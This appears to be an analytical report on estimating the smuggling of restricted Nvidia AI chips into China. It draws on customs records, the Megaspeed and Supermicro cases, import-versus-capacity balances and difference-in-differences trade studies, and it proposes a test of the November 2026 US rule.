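Commercial data firms obtain some countries' customs declarations for individual shipments. Unlike national totals, these records name the buyer and seller. They also give the declared value and a brief description of the goods, which investigators search for words such as "H100".

C4ADS (2026) compared customs records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The France-based group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) used the same kind of data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s for two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. It traced one route from Taiwan to a Vietnamese company and then to a related firm in Suzhou.

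These sums are tiny beside a gap of $3.2 billion, which is almost 240 times C4ADS's total, mainly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named. Its search misses shipments declared as "computer components" or "electric components", as the two loads seized in Kuala Lumpur were. A study like this therefore catches people who were careless, or who did not think they were doing anything wrong in the country where they filled in the form. It also covers only countries whose records are for sale, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

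The shipments also differ in size. C4ADS's average of $268,000 is less than the price of one server with eight H100s. The single consignment of 27 servers in the Earthmade indictment, if the allegation is true, was worth more than half of everything C4ADS found in three years. According to Tom's Hardware, a Hong Kong buyer called Profit New Limited traded $8.7 million of the chips in C4ADS's total on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the US tightened its rules. Without that day the total would be under $5 million.

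The $13.4 million is a lower bound only if the shipments were what they seem. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a chip that goes there from Taiwan and then leaves again may have had a legitimate reason for at least the first leg of the trip. Several of the valuable shipments lacked entries for freight, insurance or weight, and some had suspiciously round values. These oddities make deceit more likely, but they also make the dollar figures less reliable.

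The same sort of records can show billions of dollars in exports when exporters have nothing to hide. The New York Times and the data firm ImportGenius counted at least $5.6 billion of technology that Aivres, an American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur, exported from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. Those exports were apparently lawful, and their descriptions in the records were clear enough to add up their value.

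## Comparing chip imports with the capacity to install them

Shipment records like those for Aivres show what reached Southeast Asia, but not whether it stayed there. An AI server is of little use until somebody installs it in a building with enough electricity and cooling. An estimator can therefore compare the number of chips that a company or country imported with the number it could have put to work. The balance is

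missing chips = I − K − R − W

where I is the number of chips imported, K the number installed, R the number lawfully sent on, and W the number in warehouses or in transit. All four must cover the same chip models up to the same date. For a single company, R also includes lawful sales to other buyers in the same country.

A hypothetical company has imported 100,000 chips. Inspectors find 70,000 installed, export permits cover 5,000 and a warehouse holds 10,000, which leaves 15,000 missing. If the inspectors overlooked a hall with 7,000 chips, only 8,000 are missing. Raising the installed count by a tenth cuts the estimate of missing chips by nearly half, because that estimate is a small difference between large numbers.

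| Term | Where to look | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Imports (I) | Customs totals; shipment records that name the buyer | Vague descriptions of goods |
| Installed chips (K) | Data-centre registers, grid connections, satellite images, the seller's inspections | Registers include unbuilt sites; images show cooling units and substations but not chips |
| Lawful re-exports (R) | Export declarations and permits, such as those Malaysia has required since July 2025 | Chips leave inside finished servers under another customs code |
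| Stock (W) | Warehouse audits, delivery dates | Companies seldom publish it |

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is the company with the most complete public figures. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It imported at least 136,000 chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000 of them. The hardware containing the imported chips was worth at least $4.6 billion, according to the Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. That is about $34,000 per chip, a normal price for chips bought in complete servers.

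These figures give only I and K. The difference of 50,000 still includes any lawful re-exports or stock, so the number missing could be much lower. The difference is also sensitive to counting errors. If imports were 5% lower than reported and installed chips 5% higher, it would be 39,000, and with both errors reversed it would be 61,000. Any chips that arrived after Nvidia's staff had visited a site would also appear to be missing, even if Megaspeed had installed them the following week.

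Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit could supply the missing terms if it separated installed machines from stored ones and outsiders could check it. Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent its imported AI hardware on to other countries, which bears directly on R.

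The US inquiry began earlier, in 2024, when the Commerce Department opened it after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The Justice Department is running a parallel criminal investigation but had not charged Megaspeed by late November 2026, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

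On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. The filing, quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, cites a "significant risk" that the firms are or will become involved in diversion. An estimator can reasonably raise the probability that some chips were diverted, but the filing gives no quantity, so it is no reason to prefer an estimate of 50,000 to one of 20,000.

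### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, as well as a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker, with conspiring to send servers to China through a Southeast Asian buyer they call "Company-1". Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

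Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The indictment does not name the firm, and Reuters could not immediately reach OBON for comment.

The much-quoted $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure for servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there, about a fifth of the purchases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They also allege in the indictment that "most" of the servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI models the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

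The case is a reason to be cautious about inventory counts. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and their associates set up thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers in the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse of these replicas in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check that December, the broker and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

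Paper records were no more reliable, if the allegations are true. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes false leases, meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, and an effort to have a "friendly" auditor do the review. An estimator who accepted the leases and the warehouse count would have found that K + W equalled I and concluded that nothing was missing.

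Epoch AI attributes roughly 80,000 chips to the case. At eight chips per server, they would fill 10,000 servers, so thousands of replicas could have taken the place of a large share of those servers. The replicas fooled inspectors who looked at boxes and stickers. Inspectors would have been much harder to fool if they had switched on a random sample, read the serial numbers from the chips' electronics and compared them with the factory's list.

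A physical count is too high if some of the machines are fakes and too low if the company has sites the inspectors never saw. The Megaspeed difference would be a minimum estimate of leakage only if the inspectors had visited every site and nothing lawful explained the uncounted chips.

### Checking the claim against electricity

Electricity is harder to fake than a row of boxes, because the utility keeps its own records. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of 14.3 kilowatts for its own server with eight B200s and 10.2 kilowatts for the version with eight H100s. That is about 1.8 and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server. If half of the 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case were B200s and the others H100s or similar, they would need

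(40,000 × 1.79 kW) + (40,000 × 1.28 kW) ≈ 123 megawatts

If cooling and power losses add another 30%, the buyer would have needed about 160 megawatts. Even the lower count of 62,000 chips would have needed more than 120 megawatts.

In May 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in "a small data center in Bangkok", according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes a Japanese company's plan for a site near Bangkok, where the chips would need about 8 megawatts before cooling. Company-1's purchases would have filled 17 sites of that size, far more than a small data centre could hold. This is consistent with the prosecutors' allegation that the company lacked space.

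The check would not have flagged Company-1 at first, though. Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Supermicro in the 2024 fiscal year, making it the manufacturer's 11th-largest customer, according to Fortune (2026). At $35,000 per chip in a complete server, that would buy about 2,800 chips drawing less than 4 megawatts, which a small site could plausibly support. The $510 million of servers from the spring of 2025 would have contained roughly 13,000 to 16,000 chips. If they were all B200s, Company-1 would have needed another 23 to 29 megawatts within a few weeks. Running the check on each large order, instead of once when the customer signs up, would show when purchases exceeded the capacity of the customer's buildings.

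New cloud companies all order machines for data halls they have yet to fill, so a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign in itself. A seller who refused all such orders would turn away honest customers along with smugglers. But the seller could reasonably ask for a contract with a named utility and call the utility to confirm it.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the largest number of chips a site can run:

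maximum K = grid power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

A 50-megawatt connection could support about 21,000 B200s at full load, assuming 1.79 kilowatts per B200 and an overhead factor of 1.3. This is an upper limit, so a company that imported 15,000 would pass a comparison of imports with capacity even if it had resold them all to buyers in Shanghai. Operators can also install more than 21,000 by running them below full power.

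For Megaspeed, the same calculation helps show where to look. If the 50,000 missing chips, 80% of them B200s, were all running at a site that Nvidia's staff never visited, that site would draw up to 84 megawatts before cooling. The local grid operator would certainly know about a customer that large, but would not notice chips stored in a warehouse, which draw no power.

### Counting by country

Most importers have drawn less public attention than Megaspeed, so estimators often have to start with figures for a whole country. Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip imports, released on 27 October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries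 combined.

The explorer helps estimate I, but customs data alone cannot show whether a chip stayed where it was last declared. A server that enters Malaysia openly and leaves undeclared may still be counted in Malaysia's total, unless Chinese customs recorded its arrival and the compilers corrected for it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is about 3% of the world's computing power. If none of those chips had been reassigned to China, they would make up as much as a sixth of the 18% credited to third countries. The fraction would be lower today because the world total has grown since then.

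An estimator can compare chip imports with lists of known installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in the United States and 15% in China. The difference between China's 15% of installed capacity and its 10% of supply cannot be read as smuggled chips, because the first figure covers a set of large machines known by early 2025 and the second covers all chips from 2022 to late 2026. A national comparison needs a register of installed chips that covers the same chips and dates as the customs data, and few governments keep one.

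Since November 2026, Malaysia's government has been trying to obtain the names of chip importers and to make data centres disclose their chips and power. With importers' names, officials could compare imports with capacity for each company as well as for the whole country, which would make gaps easier to explain or investigate. They could also check a data centre's declared chips against its power use. A data centre that declares 10,000 B200s should be able to draw about 18 megawatts before cooling. If its meter never passes 2 megawatts, it has either idle machines or fewer chips than it claims.

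Another Malaysian measure may make the chips harder to count. NextShark reports that the government will tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms on the US list. If operators respond by removing Megaspeed's servers, a later inspection will find fewer than 86,000 chips there even if none were diverted. An inventory taken before the servers are moved would be much more useful.

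### Gaps with innocent causes

Fast growth alone can make a country's imports look suspicious. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reported in 2025 that Malaysia had attracted over $25 billion of data-centre investment in 18 months. Half of that would buy about 350,000 chips if AI servers cost $35,000 per chip. Investors spread such spending over years and do not always carry it out, but it is large enough that it could explain a few billion dollars of extra imports without any smuggling.

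Server factories create another kind of gap between chip imports and the capacity to install them. *AI server supply chain expansion accelerates across Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026) describes manufacturers racing to build plants and add production lines in Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. Such a plant may import accelerator cards under code 8473.30 and export finished servers under 8471.50. A trade balance for 8473.30 alone would show thousands of cards entering the country and none leaving. To correct this, R should include the chips inside exported servers.

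Buyers also stockpile. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose sharply in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its rules, and that purchases accelerated again in 2025 before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Some of those buyers may have been smugglers, but legitimate data-centre companies that feared losing their supply also had reason to buy early.

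If an importer is a wholesaler, chips awaiting sale are easy to mistake for missing ones. Thairath Online found that OBON was registered as a trader of computers and parts and had registered capital of 100 million baht, or about $3 million. A wholesaler doesn't need its own data centre, so the fair comparison would be between its imports and its customers' capacity to install them. This explanation doesn't fit the allegations against Company-1, because the false documents presented it as the final user of the servers.

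Installation delay is probably the most common innocent cause of a gap between chips imported and chips running. If a company imports 10,000 chips a month and takes four months to install each batch, it will always have 40,000 chips that are not yet running. Doubling its imports raises this to 80,000, even if no chips are diverted. How long the gap lasts is therefore more informative than its size. If the chips are idle only because a building isn't ready, the gap should shrink within months once deliveries stop.

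The Megaspeed imports that Bloomberg counted ended in November 2025. By November 2026, the company should be able to show that it has installed, stored or lawfully sold most of the 50,000 chips. If it cannot, delay is no longer a good explanation.

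## Measuring how trade responds when the rules change

Building delays, stockpiles and server factories can all make a country's chip imports look suspicious, but they seldom change in the same month as US export rules. If server shipments to Kuala Lumpur jump after the United States bars exports of a chip to China, while shipments to Madrid carry on as before, diversion becomes a more likely explanation for the jump. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change on routes that smugglers probably would not use from the change on routes they probably would.

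### Exposed and unexposed routes

With many routes and many months of data, an estimator would normally fit an equation like this one:

log Y(r,t) = a(r) + m(t) + b × E(r) × Post(t) + e(r,t)

Y(r,t) is the value of servers shipped on route r in month t. E(r) is the route's exposure, or how well it suits diverted goods, based on data that predate the rule. Post(t) is 0 before the rule takes effect and 1 afterwards.

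The term a(r) is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each route, that removes permanent differences between routes, such as airport size or distance from Taiwan. The fixed effect for the month, m(t), removes whatever affects all routes at once, such as the launch of a new Nvidia chip or a world shortage of memory. The coefficient b measures how much more trade grew on exposed routes than on unexposed ones once the rule applied, and e(r,t) is the remaining noise.

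Because the equation uses logarithms, b describes proportional growth. If b is 0.5, trade on a route with an exposure of 1 is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as large as it would otherwise have been. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the equation cannot include months with no trade, which are common on small routes. Many economists therefore use a Poisson regression instead.

The method assumes that exposed and unexposed routes would have grown at the same rate without the rule. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the routes grew at the same rate beforehand by estimating a separate b for each month before and after the change (an "event study"). If the exposed routes were already growing faster six months before the rule, the estimate is not very reliable.

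### Building a measure of exposure

The exposure score has to use data from before the rule, because smuggling itself changes trade patterns. A score based on Malaysia's 2025 trade with China would already reflect the server smuggling it is meant to predict.

Zou and Gong (2026), in *Just passing through?*, studied how US tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 changed trade through Vietnam. They calculated each Vietnamese firm's exposure to the tariffs from what it had exported beforehand. More exposed firms went on to import more from China and export more to the United States.

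No standard index exists for AI chips, but three kinds of data would make a reasonable one. The first is the share of a country's electronics re-exports that goes to Hong Kong and China, because traders there already know the route. The second is the number of cargo flights to Chinese airports, because servers usually travel by air. The third is the share of cargo that passes through a free zone without clearing import customs.

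The estimator can combine the measures by rescaling each one so that the lowest airport scores 0 and the highest scores 1, then averaging the results. The figures in this table are invented.

| Airport | Electronics re-exports going to Hong Kong and China | Weekly cargo flights to Hong Kong and China | Cargo passing through the free zone | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 35 | 36% | 0.8 |
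| B | 10% | 15 | 8% | 0.2 |
| C | 55% | 50 | 40% | 1.0 |
| D | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |

For A, the three rescaled values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Equal weights are arbitrary, so it is worth repeating the analysis with each measure alone. A result that appears with free-zone traffic but not with the other two measures may reflect something else about airports with large free zones.

### A worked example with invented numbers

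Suppose airports A and B each receive $100 million of servers a month in the six months before a rule bars exports of a chip to China. In the six months after, A receives $180 million a month and B receives $120 million. If A's shipments would have grown as much as B's without the rule, A would have received $120 million a month, so the excess is $60 million a month.

But B has an exposure of 0.2, so some of its own growth may be diversion. The equation allows for this:

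b = (log 1.8 − log 1.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.676

Without the rule, A would have received $180 million ÷ e^(0.676 × 0.8), or about $105 million. The same calculation for B also gives $105 million. The excess is $75 million at A and $15 million at B, for a total of $90 million a month, 50% more than the estimate from the simple comparison. At $35,000 per chip in a complete server, that would be about 2,600 chips a month.

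The larger figure depends on the effect rising steadily with exposure. Comparing only two airports cannot test this, but including C and D could. If C's imports had grown no faster than A's, either the exposure score or the rule's effect would be in doubt.

### European goods that never reached Armenia

The best model for estimating chip leakage is a study of sanctions on Russia. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) examines monthly exports from the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom between January 2017 and December 2023. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, direct exports to Russia more than halved, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia, rose sharply.

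That rise alone could have come from local demand, so they added a third comparison, between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods. In simplified form, their equation is

log X(p,c,t) = a(p,c) + m(p,t) + n(c,t) + b × S(p) × N(c) × Post(p,t) + e(p,c,t)

where X is exports of product p to country c in month t, S marks sanctioned products and N marks the three neighbours. The term a(p,c) removes a country's lasting taste for a product, m(p,t) removes worldwide swings in the product's trade, and n(c,t) removes booms and slumps in the country as a whole. What remains is the extra growth of sanctioned goods, in those countries, after the sanctions.

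That extra growth was between 25% and 45%, depending on the type of goods. Exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had moved together before the war. A gap opened in April 2022 and widened until the end of the summer. Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that new supply routes took two to four months to establish. The three countries' own exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose to about 3.3 times the level implied by the trend in other goods.

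They also combined this design with the mirror comparison of customs records. About half of the additional goods never appeared in the neighbours' import statistics, probably because they stayed in Russia instead of crossing it as declared. Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic had recorded 89% to 110% of the vehicle parts that European exporters declared, but in 2022 they recorded 30%. The same test on EU trade with India, which has no land border with the customs union, showed no significant increase in missing goods.

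*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), a later version of the paper, estimates that this rerouting offset less than 10% of the sanctions' impact. But for more than 450 products, the extra exports to Russia's neighbours came to over half of the fall in direct exports to Russia, and for portable computers they exceeded it. Like portable computers, AI servers are compact, expensive and hard to replace, so the figure for computers is probably a better guide to them than the average.

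For chips, the third comparison would be between AI servers and other electronics on the same routes. It would control for a worldwide AI boom and a general boom in Malaysia, but not for a boom in Malaysian data centres. That boom would raise imports of the controlled product into the exposed country after the rules change, so this equation could not distinguish it from diversion. Imports into hubs are therefore a poor outcome to study on their own. China's recorded imports from the hubs are a better one, because growth in Malaysian data centres should not raise them.

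### American rifles and Mexican homicides

Dube, Dube and García-Ponce (2013), in *Cross-Border Spillover*, studied the expiry of the US assault weapons ban in September 2004. California kept its own ban, but Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none, so rifles became easier to buy along their part of the Mexican border than along California's.

They measured exposure by distance to a border crossing outside California. They compared 106 Mexican municipalities within 100 miles of the border from 2002 to 2006, using municipality and year fixed effects, and interacted closeness to such a crossing with the years after 2004. A separate term accounted for violence rising near the border in general. Being 100 miles closer to such a crossing was associated with a 60% larger rise in homicides, which implies about 238 extra deaths a year in the area, or 21% of all its homicides.

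Dube and colleagues supported this with several checks. They found no significant difference in the quarterly figures before the ban expired, and a jump in the quarter after. Mexican soldiers seized more rifles near the crossings, but not significantly more handguns, which the ban had not covered. They noted that if rifles bought in Arizona also reached the Californian end of the border, their estimate would be too low. But only three of the 38 municipalities directly on the border lie next to California, so the simpler comparison between the two parts of the border relies on very little data.

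The original ban in 1994 produced no significant fall in homicides, which weakens the evidence. Dube and colleagues argue that this is because party competition had not yet upset the arrangements between drug cartels and local officials. A sceptic might suspect that something besides the supply of rifles changed in 2004.

The study has a major advantage over any study of chip controls because Congress fixed the expiry date ten years in advance, so it could not have been a response to violence in Mexico. BIS, by contrast, tightens rules where it sees diversion. National Law Review reports that the US government chose the five countries in the November 2026 rule because it considered the risk of diversion there elevated. If smuggling through them was already rising, the exposed routes were on a different trend before the rule took effect, and comparing them with other routes will give a biased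 estimate.

### Research on the chip controls themselves

No published study appears to apply this design to the diversion of AI chips. The closest is *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), by three economists at the European Commission's research centre. It follows 32 product codes in the semiconductor supply chain from January 2017 to August 2024, across four rounds of US controls, and compares controlled products bound for China with other products and destinations.

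American chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion above the earlier annual average. Equipment exports from the EU rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%. The increase became clear after about eight months and persisted. Third countries' chip exports rose at first, but the change turned negative after a similar delay.

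These results show substitution more than leakage. A Dutch or Japanese company that sells its own machine to a Chinese factory may be acting lawfully, and customs codes do not separate such sales from re-exports. The delay is still useful to know, because an estimator who stopped three months after a rule would have missed most of the change in equipment and got the direction wrong for chips.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses similar methods to measure how the controls affected the finances of the companies they targeted. It provides no evidence on how much hardware got through.

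### What each rule change can show

A rule change is most useful for measuring how trade responds when it affects only some routes, comes without warning, and no other changes happen in the same month. None of the chip rules meets all three conditions.

| Change | What a comparison might show | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first broad controls | Whether server imports rose at exposed hubs | Separate limits on Nvidia's sales from August 2022; the A800 and H800 soon filled the gap; the AI boom began within weeks |
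| October 2023, tighter limits and more countries | Whether trade moved from Vietnam or the UAE to hubs that stayed open, such as Malaysia | Buying ahead; Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose at the same time |
| January to May 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | How far buyers hurry before a deadline | BIS never enforced the rule |
| April to August 2025, H20 licence requirement | Whether smuggling rose when a lawful chip disappeared and fell when it returned | A short period with several other policy changes |
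| July 2025, Malaysian permits | Whether trade moved from Malaysia to Thailand or Indonesia | The H20 decision came the same month; exporters gained a reason to hide shipments |
| January 2026, case-by-case licences for the H200 | Whether lawful supply reduces smuggling | Few H200s shipped; Beijing discouraged foreign chips |

The October 2023 rule looks like the most promising change to study, because it imposed a licence requirement on some third countries but not others. *Nvidia bị cấm xuất khẩu ngay lập tức một số loại chip*, from the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet, reports that companies expected the rule to take effect in mid-November, but the US government told Nvidia in October that it applied to the company's data-centre chips immediately. Chinese firms had been trying to rush orders through, but found it hard because the chips were scarce. An estimator would have to choose between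 two starting dates, and the months just before both were unusual.

China's import figures are the safer series for measuring the effect of the Malaysian permits, because a fall in Malaysia's recorded exports after July 2025 could simply mean that exporters had stopped declaring their shipments.

Chinese policy can also distort the later comparisons. In November 2025 Beijing issued guidance requiring new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). The same article covers a White House decision to block another Nvidia chip designed for China. The guidance reduces demand for smuggled chips and the block increases it, so the monthly total shows only the net effect.

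### The three months without the H20

Chinese companies lost their main legal source of Nvidia AI chips in April 2025. Nvidia said the new licence requirement would cost it $5.5 billion, according to AP's *Nvidia shares fall*. On 24 July the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China since the restriction.

The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centres for Chinese AI groups. Voice of Nigeria's *Nvidia AI Chips Worth $1B Slip Into China Despite U.S.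 Ban* reports that the distributors, from provinces including Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui, also sold H100s and H200s. Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products is inefficient.

The report does not show that barring the H20 caused $1 billion of smuggling, because it gives no comparable figure for the three months before. Distributors may have been selling just as much in January. The start of B200 sales in May is also weak evidence, because Nvidia's supply of Blackwell chips was growing everywhere, and dealers could have received their first ones that spring whatever Washington did about the H20.

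If the contracts used Chinese prices, $1 billion bought only about 30,000 to 50,000 H100e, even assuming every chip was a B200. Epoch AI's median estimate for all of 2025 is 480,000 H100e, or an average of 120,000 per quarter. The Financial Times probably saw a minority of the trade, so its figure is useful as a lower bound but can't show how the trade changed.

A difference-in-differences test would compare China's recorded server imports from exposed hubs with its imports from other places, month by month through 2025. If imports from the hubs rose relative to the others from May and fell from August, the pattern would be hard to attribute to the AI boom, which did not reverse that summer. There are two reasons not to expect a clear result. First, new routes around the sanctions on Russia took two to four months to set up, about as long as the H20 episode lasted, although chip smugglers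 already had routes. Second, China itself restricted H20 imports, so the legal alternative to smuggling never fully returned.

Other rules changed in the same weeks. In May the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and warned about "diversion tactics", days after the United States and China agreed to suspend most of their tariffs on each other, as NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules* reported. Lower tariffs would encourage trade on every route to China, so the month effect should absorb part of their impact. The warning mattered more to exposed routes, where it would have reduced trade just as the H20 restriction increased it.

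### Buying ahead and changing routes

Buying ahead can make the estimate too low or too high, depending on the rule. If Chinese companies stock up before a ban, they need fewer smuggled servers for a while. In the invented example, a stockpile that replaced $20 million of smuggling a month would cut A's imports from $180 million to $160 million, and the simple estimate would fall from $60 million to $40 million. When a rule is about to close the hub itself, buyers rush goods into the hub, and the drop that follows looks too large. Leaving out the months on either side of the change helps, as long as enough months remain.

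Smugglers who change routes distort the estimate more. Suppose they respond to inspections at A by moving $20 million of servers a month to B. A now receives $160 million and B receives $140 million. The simple estimate is 160 − 140 = $20 million, although the smuggling still amounts to $60 million. Each dollar that moves lowers the estimate by two dollars, because it reduces trade on the exposed route and increases trade on the route that is supposed to show normal growth.

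The best comparison routes are therefore ones that smugglers would find awkward to use, even if they are less like the exposed route in other respects. Studying the total across all possible hubs also helps, because shifts between hubs don't change it. Dube and colleagues tested for this problem directly by checking whether homicides in one municipality followed those in neighbouring ones, and found no evidence that they did. An equivalent test for chips would check whether imports at B rise in the months when inspectors are busiest at A.

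### Chipmaking tools from Singapore and Malaysia

Production can also move between countries without anyone breaking a rule. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the previous year's total. Its direct imports from the United States fell more than 34% to about $2 billion, their lowest since 2017. These figures come from Nikkei Asia's analysis of Chinese customs data, *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

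A study that treated Singapore and Malaysia as exposed would find the same pattern that smuggling produces. But Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the main reason was the lawful expansion of American toolmakers' factories in the region. Lam Research was building capacity in Malaysia, while Applied Materials and KLA manufactured in Singapore. KLA finished the first phase of a $200 million expansion there in October 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

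Direct imports from the United States fell by about $1 billion, but imports from the two Southeast Asian countries rose by at least $2.5 billion, so rerouting of existing American trade could explain at most two-fifths of the increase. The three toolmakers also reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in the 2025 fiscal year, far more than one would expect from customs records of American shipments.

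Exports of AI servers could raise the same false alarm, because Supermicro and Wiwynn assemble them in Johor. Before treating a rise in server exports as suspicious, an analyst should list the factories that opened in the country and the month each began shipping, because fixed effects cannot remove the effect of a factory that opens partway through the period.

Zou and Gong found that some firms in Vietnam passed Chinese goods along while others did real processing, on different timelines, and that a large share of the extra local supply contained Chinese parts. A customs total for the country combines both kinds of trade.

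### A test of the November 2026 rule

The rule of 19 November 2026 is the first to require licences for the main Southeast Asian hubs, so it offers a chance to learn what they had been doing before. The test needs these monthly series for each country from at least January 2024:

- exports of servers and accelerator cards (codes 8471.50 and 8473.30) from Taiwan and the United States to that country;
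- Chinese and Hong Kong imports under the same codes from that country, with the number of machines as well as the value;
- the country's own recorded exports to China and Hong Kong, to see whether the mirror gap changes;
- dealers' prices in China for B200 and H200 servers.

Nvidia's sales by billing location are a poor substitute for trade data. Its Singapore subsidiary's 2025 revenue of $104 billion, up 72%, includes some sales to Taiwan and China, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

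Japan, South Korea and Australia would make reasonable comparison countries, since all three are building AI data centres and none is on the list. India's imports should be tracked in a separate series, outside the comparison group. Some of the shipments that C4ADS traced passed through India, so smugglers who leave Malaysia might well go there.

Only five countries are on the list, so ordinary standard errors will be unreliable. Researchers can instead recalculate the effect as if the rule had applied to a different five countries, and repeat this for other groups of five. With 25 countries there are 53,130 possible groups. If fewer than one in twenty show a fall as large as the real group's, chance is a poor explanation for the real fall.

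The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which complicates the timing. The halt may be temporary while the companies work out how to comply, according to the story, which CNA republished. It will probably cause server imports into the four countries to collapse whether or not their buyers had been smuggling, so a fall in the first series alone will not prove that they had.

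The halt could still help with the second series, because it cuts off honest buyers and smugglers together, for reasons largely unrelated to what any one of them did. If China had been receiving AI servers through Malaysia, those arrivals should stop a few months after the warehouses in Malaysia empty. Ordinary servers from factories in Johor need no licence and should keep coming. A fall concentrated in machines worth $200,000 or more would therefore suggest that AI servers had been reaching China through Malaysia.

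Brazil is on the list of five, but the reported halt does not cover it. Comparing Brazil with the other four countries could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of Nvidia's decision, though its distance from China makes it a weak match.

| Result over several months | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|
| Costly servers from the hubs to China fall, and Chinese dealers' prices rise | Chips had been moving on through the hubs |
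| Imports into the hubs fall, but Chinese imports from them do not | The chips had mostly stayed, for local use or rental to Chinese customers |
| Chinese imports shift from the hubs to India or another unlisted country | Past diversion, now on a new route |
| Hub imports recover once BIS grants licences, and Chinese imports never fell | Little re-export through the recorded trade |

The second result would not rule out leakage through the hubs, because Chinese companies can also rent computing power there. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that Southeast Asia would hold about 75% of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The reported pause has already affected Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance,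 the owner of TikTok. Servers for such a deal would appear in a hub's import figures but not in China's.

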